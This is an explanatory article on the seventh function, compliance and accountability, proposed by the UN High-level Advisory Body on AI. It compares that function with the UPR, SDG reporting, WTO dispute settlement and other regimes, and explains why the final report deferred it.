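# Compliance and accountability for AI norms: the seventh function proposed by the UN AI Advisory Body

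## What was the UN AI Advisory Body, and what was it asked to do?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. Two months later it published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), listing seven functions that an international regime for AI should carry out. The seventh, "compliance and accountability based on norms", covers rules that might legally bind states, ways to check compliance, and consequences for violations. The Advisory Body ranked it the most demanding of the seven. It deferred this function in its final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

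### Members and mandate

Guterres first proposed such a group in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, but set it up only after the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT's release. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the UN chose members from 33 countries out of over 2,000 nominations, and the mandate ran for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Some accounts give 38 members. The mandate provided for 38 plus a "member Secretary", evidently Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and the only person on the roster with no country listed.

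*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the body's members. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet, co-chaired it. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, came from business. The academics included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Nighat Dad, who directed the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, came from civil society. Other members included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who lectures at the Pontifical Gregorian University.

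All the members served in a personal capacity. Artigas did not speak for Spain, nor Manyika for Google, and Microsoft's place on the roster is not evidence of what Microsoft would accept. Members from these companies still had an interest in the outcome, because binding rules on advanced AI would affect companies like theirs first. Both reports represent what the members called "a majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so a sentence in either report is weak evidence of what any one member thought.

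The reports are also not binding. The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, a short mandate it reprinted in an annex, describe its work as expert contributions to existing debates among governments. The members had to deliver a first report, with a high-level analysis of options for international governance, by 31 December 2023. The second report, due by 31 August 2024, "may" give "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI.

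That "may" allowed the Advisory Body to propose an agency but did not require it to. Other clauses discouraged such a proposal, because members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". The Advisory Body could therefore fulfil its mandate without recommending an agency, and it did not recommend one.

The UN AI Advisory Body worked quickly. Its members met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023, according to the timeline in its later slide presentation, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report came out on 21 December. The final report followed on 19 September 2024, nineteen days late but three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that Guterres had wanted the recommendations to feed into.

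### Why an agency was under discussion

The idea for the agency in the mandate came from a debate that had grown rapidly in the spring of 2023. The usual model for such an agency was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting them to weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body later summarised the arrangement as one in which states comply with these safeguards in return for technical help with peaceful nuclear power.

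Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA". An international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Models below the threshold would be exempt. The three thought the systems then on sale carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the authority would have had little or nothing to inspect in 2023.

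The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures chaired by former Irish president Mary Robinson, were more specific about the legal route. They wanted one or more countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency. Their models were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson dated that call to May 2023 and looked to the Advisory Body for "bold and ambitious recommendations" on it. In *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, the Future of Life Institute also asked for intergovernmental organisations like the IAEA, and for strict national licensing and auditing of the most powerful systems.

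At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres said he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Asked to expand, he said that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat. He praised the IAEA more for its expertise than for its regulatory power, calling it a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

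Five weeks later his position was even looser. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. These institutions are very different. An AI body modelled on the IPCC, for example, would write assessments but would not carry out inspections.

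Guterres also told the Council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". The lack of a trace is the biggest problem for the IAEA comparison, since nuclear inspectors have specific materials to look for. OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking computing power and energy use instead of the software, which might detect a very large project but not the copying of a finished model.

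He announced the Advisory Body in the same speech, "as a first step". At its launch in October, Guterres did not mention an agency in his remarks, which the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He asked for preliminary recommendations on international governance, on a shared understanding of risks, and on opportunities. But the idea of an agency persisted. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article on the Yale Journal of International Affairs website, compared institutional models and found that international leaders seemed to suggest a global agency or something close to it most often. The article advised the UN against creating an overly broad agency without a specific mandate.

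### Functions before form

The Advisory Body set out what an international regime would have to do but postponed the question of who would do it, an approach it called "form follows function". It had reviewed eleven existing organisations, including the IAEA, ICAO and IPCC, and concluded that AI had too many uses and interested parties for an exact copy of any one to work. Particular features could still serve as lessons, such as the IPCC's way of building scientific consensus or the monitoring that the IAEA and ICAO do. Single institutions or a network could carry out the functions.

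The members did not hold to this completely. In a passage on guiding principles, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions were necessary and should be "entrusted to a new organizational structure". The United Nations' press release of the same day, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), offered "tasks for a potential institution". The members clearly had some new body in mind, but they did not specify its powers or whether it would resemble the IAEA.

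There is a good case for working in this order, because governments that would never agree on an agency may agree that somebody should collect reports of AI incidents. The drawback is that it leaves priorities vague. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) called the members' list of functions aspirational because it didn't indicate which ones would be advisable at the time.

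The seven functions appear in the interim report both as headings in the text and as labels in a diagram that stacks them by "institutional hardness", with the softest at the bottom. The table shows each heading beside its label, starting with the softest function.

| | Function, as the text describes it | Label in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies | Horizon scanning, building scientific consensus |
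| 2 | Make governance efforts around the world compatible and ground them in international norms | Interoperability and alignment with norms |
| 3 | Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | Mediating standards, safety and risk management frameworks |
| 4 | Help countries to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Facilitation of development and use, liability regimes, cross-border model training and testing |
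| 5 | Collaborate on talent, computing power, datasets and AI for the public good | International collaboration on data, compute and talent |
| 6 | Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Reporting and peer review |
| 7 | Compliance and accountability based on norms | Norm elaboration, compliance and accountability |

Horizon scanning means looking ahead for developments that could matter later, and norm elaboration means working out and negotiating the norms themselves. Kaye pointed out that the members never defined "institutional hardness", and took it to run from soft law to hard law, from assessment up to compliance. That fits the ends of the scale better than the middle, because sharing computing power and talent (function 5) needs more money and organisation than setting standards (function 3) but is not a harder kind of law. The scale makes better sense as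 a rough measure of how much authority and organisation a function requires. A panel of scientists can publish a forecast without any government accepting a new duty, whereas enforcement needs governments that have accepted one and will let somebody else judge them on it. When the UN AI Advisory Body returned to the "harder" functions in 2024, it named monitoring, verification, reporting, compliance, accountability, emergency response and enforcement, which fits this reading. The diagram does not rank the functions by importance or urgency.

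As the table shows, the headings in the text and the labels in the diagram do not quite match. The mismatch is greatest for the sixth function. Its label omits the emergency response mentioned in its heading and includes peer review, in which states examine one another's record, though the text discusses this under the seventh function. The seventh function's heading mentions only compliance and accountability, but its label adds the making of norms. A reference to "function six" or "function seven" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the text or the diagram. Haste probably explains some of this, though the members reprinted the diagram with much the same labels nine months later.

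The seventh function was described loosely from the first day. In its press release, the United Nations called it "developing binding accountability norms". In the report's passage on that function, the members wrote only that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level. They were firmer under their second guiding principle, on the public interest, where they wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that there was a need for binding norms that member states would enforce consistently.

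### What the terms mean

The words at the hard end of the scale differ in meaning, though people often use them interchangeably. Fridge temperatures in a small town's restaurants can illustrate the differences.

A *norm* is an agreed standard of conduct. If a town's restaurant association agrees that its members will keep cooked meat below 5°C, that is a norm, but a cook who ignores it breaks no law. If the town council writes the same limit into its bylaws, the limit becomes a *binding norm*. States have no equivalent council to make laws for them. A norm usually binds a state because the state has joined a treaty, and a state that doesn't join has no obligations under that treaty.

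*Compliance* is conduct that matches the norm, such as a restaurant keeping its fridge at 4°C. The restaurant can comply with the association's advice as well as with the bylaw, whether or not anyone is checking.

*Monitoring* means collecting information on what people do. For example, restaurant cooks might record the temperature twice a day and send the log to the council. The council then knows what the restaurants report, but not whether the reports are true. *Verification* is an independent check on whether conduct meets an obligation, such as an inspector taking the temperature with her own thermometer and comparing it with the legal limit. A system that relies on companies' own reports about their AI models has monitoring but no verification.

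If the inspector finds a fridge at 9°C, *accountability* is the owner's duty to answer for the breach to someone who can judge her explanation and attach consequences, here a licensing panel. Accountability does not depend on a bylaw, since the restaurant association could also summon her and remove the restaurant from its recommended list. *Enforcement* begins when someone penalizes the breach or compels the owner to fix it, so the panel fines her or shuts the kitchen until the fridge works.

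## What exactly did the seventh function propose, and how would it work?

The seventh function takes up less than a page of the interim report, in paragraphs 73 and 74. There the Advisory Body discussed what might be necessary and named three existing arrangements that a future regime could imitate: a UN review of human rights records, reporting on the UN's development goals, and the settlement of trade disputes. It did not draft a treaty or propose an agency or penalties.

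### What the two paragraphs commit to

In the first sentence of paragraph 73, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that it "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level. Taken literally, this is a statement of uncertainty, which someone could sign whether they gave such norms a one in ten chance of being necessary or thought them inevitable. The members then mentioned two negotiations already under way, on a regional AI treaty and on autonomous weapons, but did not propose extending either.

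The Advisory Body also wrote that non-binding norms could play an important role, "alone or in combination with binding norms". The word "alone" means that the seventh function would be compatible with a world that has no AI treaty, only standards that states follow voluntarily.

They also saw a limited role for the UN itself, which "cannot and should not seek to be the sole arbiter of AI governance". They made an exception for fields such as international security, where they thought the UN had "unique legitimacy to elaborate norms", which is less than enforcing them. The UN Charter already lets the Security Council bind every member state on matters of peace and security, but the advisory body's members did not suggest using that power for AI.

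The rest of paragraph 73 is about avoiding "accountability gaps". The members did not define the term, but it presumably means cases where nobody has to answer for what an AI system does. The UN could encourage states to report on themselves, and global forums could help settle disputes. The reports would have to be timely and accurate, but the members did not say who would check them.

Paragraph 74 concerns the governing institution, whose legitimacy would depend on its own accountability. The members asked for "resolute transparency" and for the prevention of conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a reasonable worry because the companies the institution would oversee also employ many of the people who understand the technology. However, the members proposed no auditor, ombudsman or court to hear complaints against the institution, and transparency alone would not oblige anyone to answer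 for the faults it revealed.

This is much more cautious than paragraph 49, under Guiding Principle 2, where the members wrote that binding norms "are needed" and that states should enforce them "consistently". The two positions probably don't contradict each other, since someone can believe that national laws are necessary and that global ones might be. Paragraph 49 is about the companies and other organisations that build, deploy and use AI, which a state can bind by passing a law, without waiting for a treaty. Paragraph 73 is about global rules, which would bind the states themselves.

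The word "consistently" is a problem for this reading. If one state fines a company for conduct that a neighboring state permits, enforcement is not consistent, and it's hard to see how it could be without a common rule and a way to notice when a state ignores it. The seventh function is meant to provide both, but the members never connected the two paragraphs.

One copy of the interim report dated December 2023 lists the seventh function in its contents as compliance and accountability "through binding norms", while the heading in the body has "based on norms". A later, laid-out copy has "based on norms" in both places. This suggests that an earlier draft committed the members to binding norms, that they softened it, and that somebody forgot to update the contents list. The laid-out copy gives some support for the last point, because its contents list still has shorter titles for the fourth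 and fifth functions than the body does, so the list was evidently not kept up to date during editing. But the softening is only an inference from one mismatched line, and we can't tell from it who wanted the change or why.

### The four hardest tasks

The interim report also lists 15 subfunctions, or narrower tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take to set up. The last four have the longest estimates.

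| Subfunction | What it would involve | Time to set up | Function whose text cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Norm elaboration | Bring interested parties together to assess whether binding or non-binding agreements are necessary, and negotiate them | 24 to 36 months | Seventh |
| 13. Enforcement | Mutual reassurance schemes, information sharing that respects commercial and national security secrets, dispute resolution, liability schemes | Over 36 months | Sixth |
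| 14. Stabilization and response | A shared emergency response capacity, "off-switches" and other stabilising measures | Over 36 months | Sixth |
| 15. Monitoring and verification | Oversight and verification schemes, "where appropriate", to ensure that AI systems comply with applicable international law | Over 36 months | Seventh |

In the last column, the members cited "Enforcement" under the sixth function, which covers monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, rather than under the seventh, compliance and accountability. As a result, dispute resolution appears in two places: paragraph 73 discusses it, but the table lists it under subfunction 13. This may just be a numbering error, but it means the cross-references from the seventh function lead to negotiation and verification and not to enforcement.

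The measures in subfunction 13 are also mild for enforcement. Mutual reassurance means that states show one another they are behaving properly. Sharing information and resolving disputes can help a norm work, but neither penalizes whoever breaks it. Only the liability schemes would clearly do that, by making someone pay for harm, and the members did not specify whether a developer, a user or a state would pay.

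The time estimates are hard to interpret because the table does not make clear whether the tasks would run side by side. Inspectors could start by checking AI systems against existing international law, such as the law of armed conflict, but they could not check compliance with a new norm until governments had agreed on it. If the verification scheme had to wait for the norm, the estimates would add up to over five years, with at least 24 months for the negotiation and more than 36 for the scheme. By comparison, the members thought a regular scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up. If governments had started negotiating on the day the interim report came out, even the longer period estimated for subfunction 12 would end on 21 December 2026.

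The members left the strictest kind of norm, a red line that bans some kind of AI system or use outright, to the consultations that followed. They asked what should trigger a red line and how anyone would police and enforce it, and offered the ban on human cloning as a possible analogy.

### The Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), governments examine one another's human rights records. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, runs the process, and each of the 193 UN members is reviewed every four and a half to five years.

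*Achieving Universality* (Lane and Storey, 2026) divides a review into four phases. In the first, preparation, the state writes a national report after consulting groups at home. The government doesn't control everything its reviewers read, because the UN human rights office adds a compilation of findings by UN bodies and experts, and a summary of submissions from non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions.

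The second phase is a three-and-a-half-hour meeting in Geneva. The state presents its report, and any other UN member can ask questions and make recommendations. In the third phase, the state responds formally to each recommendation and the Council adopts the outcome. According to the UN Development Group's guide *Universal Periodic Review*, the state chooses to "support" or "note" each recommendation and commits to carrying out only those it supports. The fourth phase is implementation, which the next review examines.

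The reviewers are other governments, and they are not neutral. Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026) cites a study by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, which found that political relations between states affect whether they make recommendations and how strong these are. The reviewed state can also evade questions. It has 70 minutes of the session to itself, and in the early years some governments spent most or all of that time on their opening presentation, leaving little for awkward questions. The Geneva organisation UPR Info analysed 84 national reports and found that only 17 per cent followed the prescribed format exactly.

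States have acted on many recommendations even though the process has no penalties. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that 48 per cent of the recommendations from the first cycle had led to action within two and a half years, and 55 per cent of those that the state had accepted. "Action" here includes partial implementation, and some governments would have taken the same steps anyway, particularly where they accepted a recommendation because they already planned to follow it.

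If a state refuses to take part, the Council's founding rules provide only that, after exhausting all efforts to encourage cooperation, the Council will "address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation". Lane and Storey describe several tests of this clause. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but took part that October after months of diplomacy. Nicaragua took part in its review in November 2024 and received 279 recommendations, then announced that it was leaving the Council and never responded to them. The Council has now postponed adopting the outcome of Nicaragua's review three times, according to *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights.

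The United States went further, announcing in August 2025 that it would not take part in the review. It submitted no national report and did not attend that November. The Council expressed regret and rescheduled the review for 10 November 2026, but the United States missed that too. According to ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), this made it the first state to ignore the process completely. A State Department spokesperson explained that "we give no credibility to the agency" (*The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN ...*, Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026).

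UPR Info (2026) argues that the Council cannot hold a review built on dialogue without the state present, but it wants civil society groups and UN experts to be able to submit information anyway. The UN will not deliberate on a response until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026). Lane and Storey, who wrote before the second absence, warned that other dissatisfied states may also withdraw if doing so has no consequences.

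In fairness to the Advisory Body, nearly all of this happened after December 2023, when the UPR still had a reputation for full participation. But the weakness was already in the rules, and it matters a great deal for AI because many of the leading developers are based in the United States. An AI review modelled on the UPR could lose its most important subject in the same way. It would also have no direct authority over those developers, since the UPR reviews only states. Another government can recommend that a state regulate its companies better, but nobody can require a company to appear before the review.

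### Reporting on the Sustainable Development Goals

The reporting model based on the Sustainable Development Goals is weaker still, because the goals are not legally binding. The UN General Assembly adopted the 17 goals in 2015, with 169 targets on issues such as poverty, health and clean water, most of them due by 2030.

A government can choose to present a "voluntary national review" at a UN forum held every year in New York. It gathers data, usually consults ministries and outside groups, and writes up its progress, following voluntary common guidelines. It then gives a short presentation and takes questions. The process ends there, with no panel to grade the review and no list of recommendations for the government to support or note.

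Only the report's readers judge it. The goals come with a shared set of statistical indicators, and readers can compare a government's account with figures published by UN agencies. If a country misses a target or doesn't report at all, the worst consequence is embarrassment. Most UN members have nonetheless presented at least one review, which suggests that an undemanding process attracts participants. The United States has not presented one, and in March 2025 its delegation told the General Assembly that it rejected the goals.

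The UN's 2025 progress report found adequate progress on only about 35 per cent of the targets it could assess. Reporting has not been enough to keep governments on schedule, though it can hardly be blamed for the shortfall, given a pandemic, several wars and a shortage of money.

Companies have no duty to report under this system, although they can contribute to their government's review. The interim report includes one idea about company reporting, under the fifth function, on talent, data and computing power. The members suggested that technology companies could publicly promise to use AI for the greater good, and that there could be reports on how AI was supporting the goals. These reports would describe the good that AI does, but a regulator trying to enforce a norm needs to know about the failures.

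The two reporting models also cover only part of the task they are meant to illustrate. Paragraph 73 cites subfunction 15, "Monitoring and verification", right after naming them. Both models involve monitoring, but neither includes verification by an independent inspector, though the outside submissions to the UPR come closer than anything in the reporting on the goals.

### Dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization

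The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the only one of the three models in which a state can lose a case. Its members have signed binding trade agreements, and a member that thinks another has broken them can bring a complaint.

The complaint starts with consultations between the two governments. If these do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. The other government can delay the panel briefly but cannot block it, because all the members, including the complainant, would have to agree to refuse it. The panel hears both governments and rules on whether the disputed measure breaks the agreements. A losing government gets a reasonable period to change the measure. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs enough to match the harm.

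That is full enforcement, but it is slow and often harms people who were not responsible for the violation. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and did not receive permission to retaliate until 2019, against $7.5 billion of trade a year. Its tariffs covered aircraft, but also Scotch whisky, wine and cheese, whose makers had nothing to do with the subsidies. Companies cannot bring cases or have cases brought against them, though they often lobby their governments to bring one.

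The system has also lost its final stage. Either side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States accused the body of exceeding its authority and blocked new appointments. The body fell below three members in December 2019 and has heard no new appeals since. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking legal force by appealing. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration instead for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

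The WTO's crisis, unlike the UPR's, was already four years old when the interim report came out, yet the members cited the WTO as an inspiration without mentioning it. They may have been thinking of the procedure rather than its present condition, and the procedure does deserve study. But it would be least useful where paragraph 73 gives the UN its strongest role. WTO agreements let governments depart from their obligations in order to protect essential security interests, and the United States maintains that no panel may second-guess such a decision. A government could easily make the same argument about a powerful AI system.

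### A hypothetical case

Suppose sixty states agree that developers must report serious AI incidents to their national regulator within three days, and that the regulator must pass the reports to an international office. A company in one of these states discovers that its model has helped an intruder disable the computer systems of several hospitals in a neighbouring country. The company fixes the fault and tells nobody. Its regulator hears about the incident from an employee but lets the matter drop, because the company is the country's largest AI developer.

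The company broke the reporting rule, and its home state did not enforce it. An international agreement of this kind would ordinarily bind only the states, so punishing the company is left to the home state, which has decided not to apply its own law.

Under a process like the UPR, the case might wait almost five years for the home state's next turn. Other states would know about the incident only if the employee disclosed it, perhaps to a campaign group, which could include it in a submission. The neighbouring country could then raise the incident in the session and recommend that the regulator investigate. The home state could spend its time on other questions and "note" the recommendation, or it could stay away, and there would be no session.

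Reporting in the style of the development goals could make things look better than they are. The home state would probably publish the number of serious incidents that its developers had reported. That number would be an accurate count of the reports, but it would be lower because the company reported nothing, and a reader might think the country was unusually safe.

The neighbouring country could complain to a forum like the WTO's if the home state had accepted the forum's authority. The neighbour would need evidence, and the company and its regulator hold nearly all of it. The home state could refuse to hand it over on the ground that it contained commercial or national security secrets, since subfunction 13 includes a promise to respect such secrets. If the neighbour won anyway and the home state still did nothing, the neighbour could impose tariffs only if the agreement allowed them.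 Somebody would also have to put a monetary value on an unreported incident, which is much harder than valuing lost aircraft sales. The neighbour could stop sharing its own incident reports in return, but then both countries would know less about dangerous faults.

The interim report leaves open whether such a rule would be binding, who would determine that an incident was serious, and whether outsiders could inspect a company's records. It postpones the division of duties between companies, governments and international organisations to the next phase of the Advisory Body's work. It also does not consider what would happen if the company moved to a state outside the agreement, where it would have no duty to report the next incident.

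## Why did the final report leave it as a future option?

The Advisory Body consulted widely on its interim report in the first half of 2024. In its final report that September, it did not reject the seventh function, but it recommended nothing that would carry it out. The Advisory Body wrote that it had considered proposing an international agency for AI, but "we are not recommending this action currently".

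The Advisory Body made seven other recommendations: an international scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for comparing AI standards, a network of centres offering training and computing power, a global fund for countries that lack these resources, a common framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest. Member states have since launched the panel and the dialogue, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025).

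None of the final report's seven recommendations would let anyone inspect a developer or penalize a state. The closest is the policy dialogue, where governments could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. That is a modest step, given that the advisory body's members complained in the same report that compliance "rests on voluntarism" and that accountability was often absent.

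### The 2024 consultation

The members reported holding 18 "deep dives" on particular topics with more than 500 experts, and receiving over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They also reported taking part in over 40 meetings with governments, UN bodies and others. Three of the deep dives were on peace and security, but none had verification or enforcement in its title. A survey of 348 AI experts, which covered risks but not who should police them, found that seven in ten were worried about harms from AI becoming substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months.

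The UN AI Advisory Body reported that the feedback "largely confirmed the need" for its list of functions. On the harder ones, such as verification and enforcement, it reported two reservations: treaty obligations would have to come first, and nobody had yet made the case for institutions to perform these functions for AI "as a technology". Someone could hold all of these views if they thought the world would need enforcement eventually but not now. Someone could also want inspectors for autonomous weapons without wanting them for AI in general. The Advisory Body didn't publish how many respondents held each view, so we can't tell whether the reservations came from most of the submissions or from a few influential ones.

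Some respondents wanted much more. A few of the international and civil society organisations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Participants in the deep dives on AI's effects on society called for binding commitments on deepfakes because they thought companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

The submissions that organisations published themselves show more clearly who wanted what. The harshest was *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for "AI" hype* (2024) by AlgorithmWatch, a human rights group based in Berlin and Zurich. It called the list of functions "shockingly under-ambitious" and the passage on the seventh "factually flawed" and underdeveloped. It objected that the members had mentioned only a regional treaty effort "underway", when both the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act were nearly finished. This is only half fair, because the AI Act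 is an EU law, not a treaty. Yet even AlgorithmWatch found it "perfectly understandable" that the UN did not think a binding global treaty feasible while conflicts between countries were increasing. It wanted the members to study existing binding laws and advise other countries on how to copy them.

Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), two rights organisations that wrote a study for the Advisory Body, gave the most detailed argument for waiting. They condensed the seven functions into four, with accountability to come last, after risk monitoring, common standards and access to technology. They considered it as urgent as the others but thought it required more agreement. They wanted a stronger version of the function than the interim report had proposed, with an agreed set of norms, a review process open to outside groups, penalties, and redress for people harmed. They doubted that reporting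 alone would close accountability gaps, and criticised the Universal Periodic Review and the voluntary reviews of the development goals for depending on dialogue with the states under review.

Other groups combined strict aims with caution about new institutions. In its comments to the UN AI Advisory Body, the Association for Progressive Communications wanted developers to answer for harms and development to halt beyond a set threshold of risk. It also worried about bureaucracy and budgets, and blamed the failings of existing UN bodies mostly on a lack of money and political commitment, which a new agency could easily face too. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed a "light-touch" UN AI Observatory in its submission *Interim Report* (2024). The observatory would coordinate research on testing and track incidents and near-misses, and its findings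 could later inform treaties or cross-border licensing. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, suggested considering taxation, competition and certification.

Business groups had other priorities. CCIA, an American technology industry association, asked for "flexible approaches that support AI innovation" (CCIA, 2024), and USCIB, a US business council, asked for a risk-based approach. Both requests are compatible with enforcement, but neither group was campaigning for an inspectorate.

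Several respondents preferred to use existing institutions. In feedback to the UN AI Advisory Body, the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås suggested that UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and other specialised agencies should each govern AI in their own fields for now. She based this partly on a forecast that artificial general intelligence was most likely decades away, so her argument weakens as the predicted time gets shorter. A 2024 white paper by the United Nations system also found no one-size-fits-all approach to functions such as enforcement and monitoring, and favoured continuing with a network of agencies. Those agencies have relevant expertise, but they also have an obvious interest in keeping their roles.

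These submissions are a small sample of the 250, and the groups that publish their comments may not be typical. Still, they support the claim that many people who wanted accountability were not asking for a global enforcement agency in 2024, though they give less support to the idea that accountability itself could wait.

### Four reasons for waiting

The members gave four reasons for leaving the harder functions aside. The legal reason, which came from the feedback, was that treaty obligations must exist before anyone can build institutions to monitor or enforce them. If that is right, governments could not create an agency until they had agreed on such obligations, even if they wanted one.

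They also wrote that the case for an agency able to check compliance and enforce rules "has not been made thus far". This is a strange finding, because their terms of reference invited them to make that case if they believed it. Perhaps they heard the arguments and found them weak, or perhaps the 39 members could not agree. They explained why several existing agencies were imperfect models for AI, but did not set out the best argument for a new agency and say where it failed.

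The members' political reason was that member states did not yet have "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation. That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to expect an agency soon, but it has no bearing on whether the world needs one. The members also did not estimate what the agency would cost, and an office that collects incident reports would cost far less than a corps of inspectors. Kaye had wondered in February 2024 whether the final report would "hesitate in the face of undoubted resistance" from the most powerful players in AI. The members did hesitate and gave governments' reluctance as one reason, though nothing in the report shows that companies pressed them to.

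Finally, the UN AI Advisory Body limited itself to "what could realistically be achieved within a year", given the shortcomings of the UN system. This ruled out the seventh function, because the members estimated that its tasks would take several years. A one-year limit is sensible for choosing what to start first, but a task isn't less important because it takes longer, and if anything, a five-year task needs to start earlier.

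### Lessons from weapons, aviation and finance

At the end of the final report, the members reviewed how governments had handled other dangerous or complicated technologies. They used chemical weapons to show that international rules can become stricter over time. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 set the first limits, followed by the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which created an inspectorate. That took 94 years, and the early rules did not stop armies from using gas in the First World War. The members drew a similar lesson from nuclear weapons, where they concluded that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient".

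Among the civilian models discussed, the IAEA has the strictest inspections. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the records with what they find, and weigh or sample the material. Seals and cameras monitor it between visits. If the agency cannot confirm that all the material is in peaceful use, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, 182 states have signed these agreements.

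Like Guterres, the members contrasted AI with nuclear material. They added that governments control much of what nuclear technology requires, whereas both companies and states hold AI's most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

This is a good objection to inspecting AI in general, but a weaker one to inspecting the most powerful models. The members noted elsewhere in the report that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggled to get enough advanced computing power. Tracking that computing power, as OpenAI's leaders had suggested, could therefore still lead inspectors to the data centres where companies train such models.

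Global Partners Digital and ECNL instead criticized the IAEA for promoting nuclear energy while also policing it, and for responding too slowly to the Fukushima disaster. The conflict of interest would matter for an AI agency meant to both spread and restrain the technology. Slowness in an emergency is less relevant to verification, which is routine work. The two organizations also praised the IAEA for making help with nuclear technology conditional on following its standards, which gives states a reason to let inspectors in.

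Civil aviation has a different incentive, because losing routes is expensive. Industry and government experts develop safety standards through ICAO, and each state then certifies its own airlines. Other states accept the certificates if they meet the common minimum, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. ICAO and individual states also carry out audits. A government that distrusts another country's supervision can refuse entry to that country's airlines.

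Something similar might have worked on the hypothetical company that concealed the attack on the hospitals. If the other states in the agreement refused to let it sell its models until its regulator did its job, it would lose customers, and the regulator could no longer protect it by failing to act. But such a ban would be harder to enforce on AI models than on planes, which have to land somewhere, because people can download a model from abroad. The members also pointed out that aviation technology is well established, and that civilian and military planes are easier to separate than civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI.

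Their most interesting example was the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty. Experts from other countries examine whether a country's laws meet FATF's recommendations and work in practice, and FATF publishes the results, along with lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The members wrote that this creates "reputational costs", but the costs are also financial, because foreign banks often apply extra checks to business with listed countries or avoid such business.

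That pressure falls unevenly. Global Partners Digital and ECNL found that FATF's punitive approach, still dominated by the Global North, had done disproportionate harm to developing countries and vulnerable groups. The pressure also has less effect on a country that others cannot avoid dealing with. In 2016 FATF's reviewers faulted the United States for doing too little to identify the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A similar review of AI regulators would also have less effect on the countries where the leading developers are based.

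### Does a treaty have to come first?

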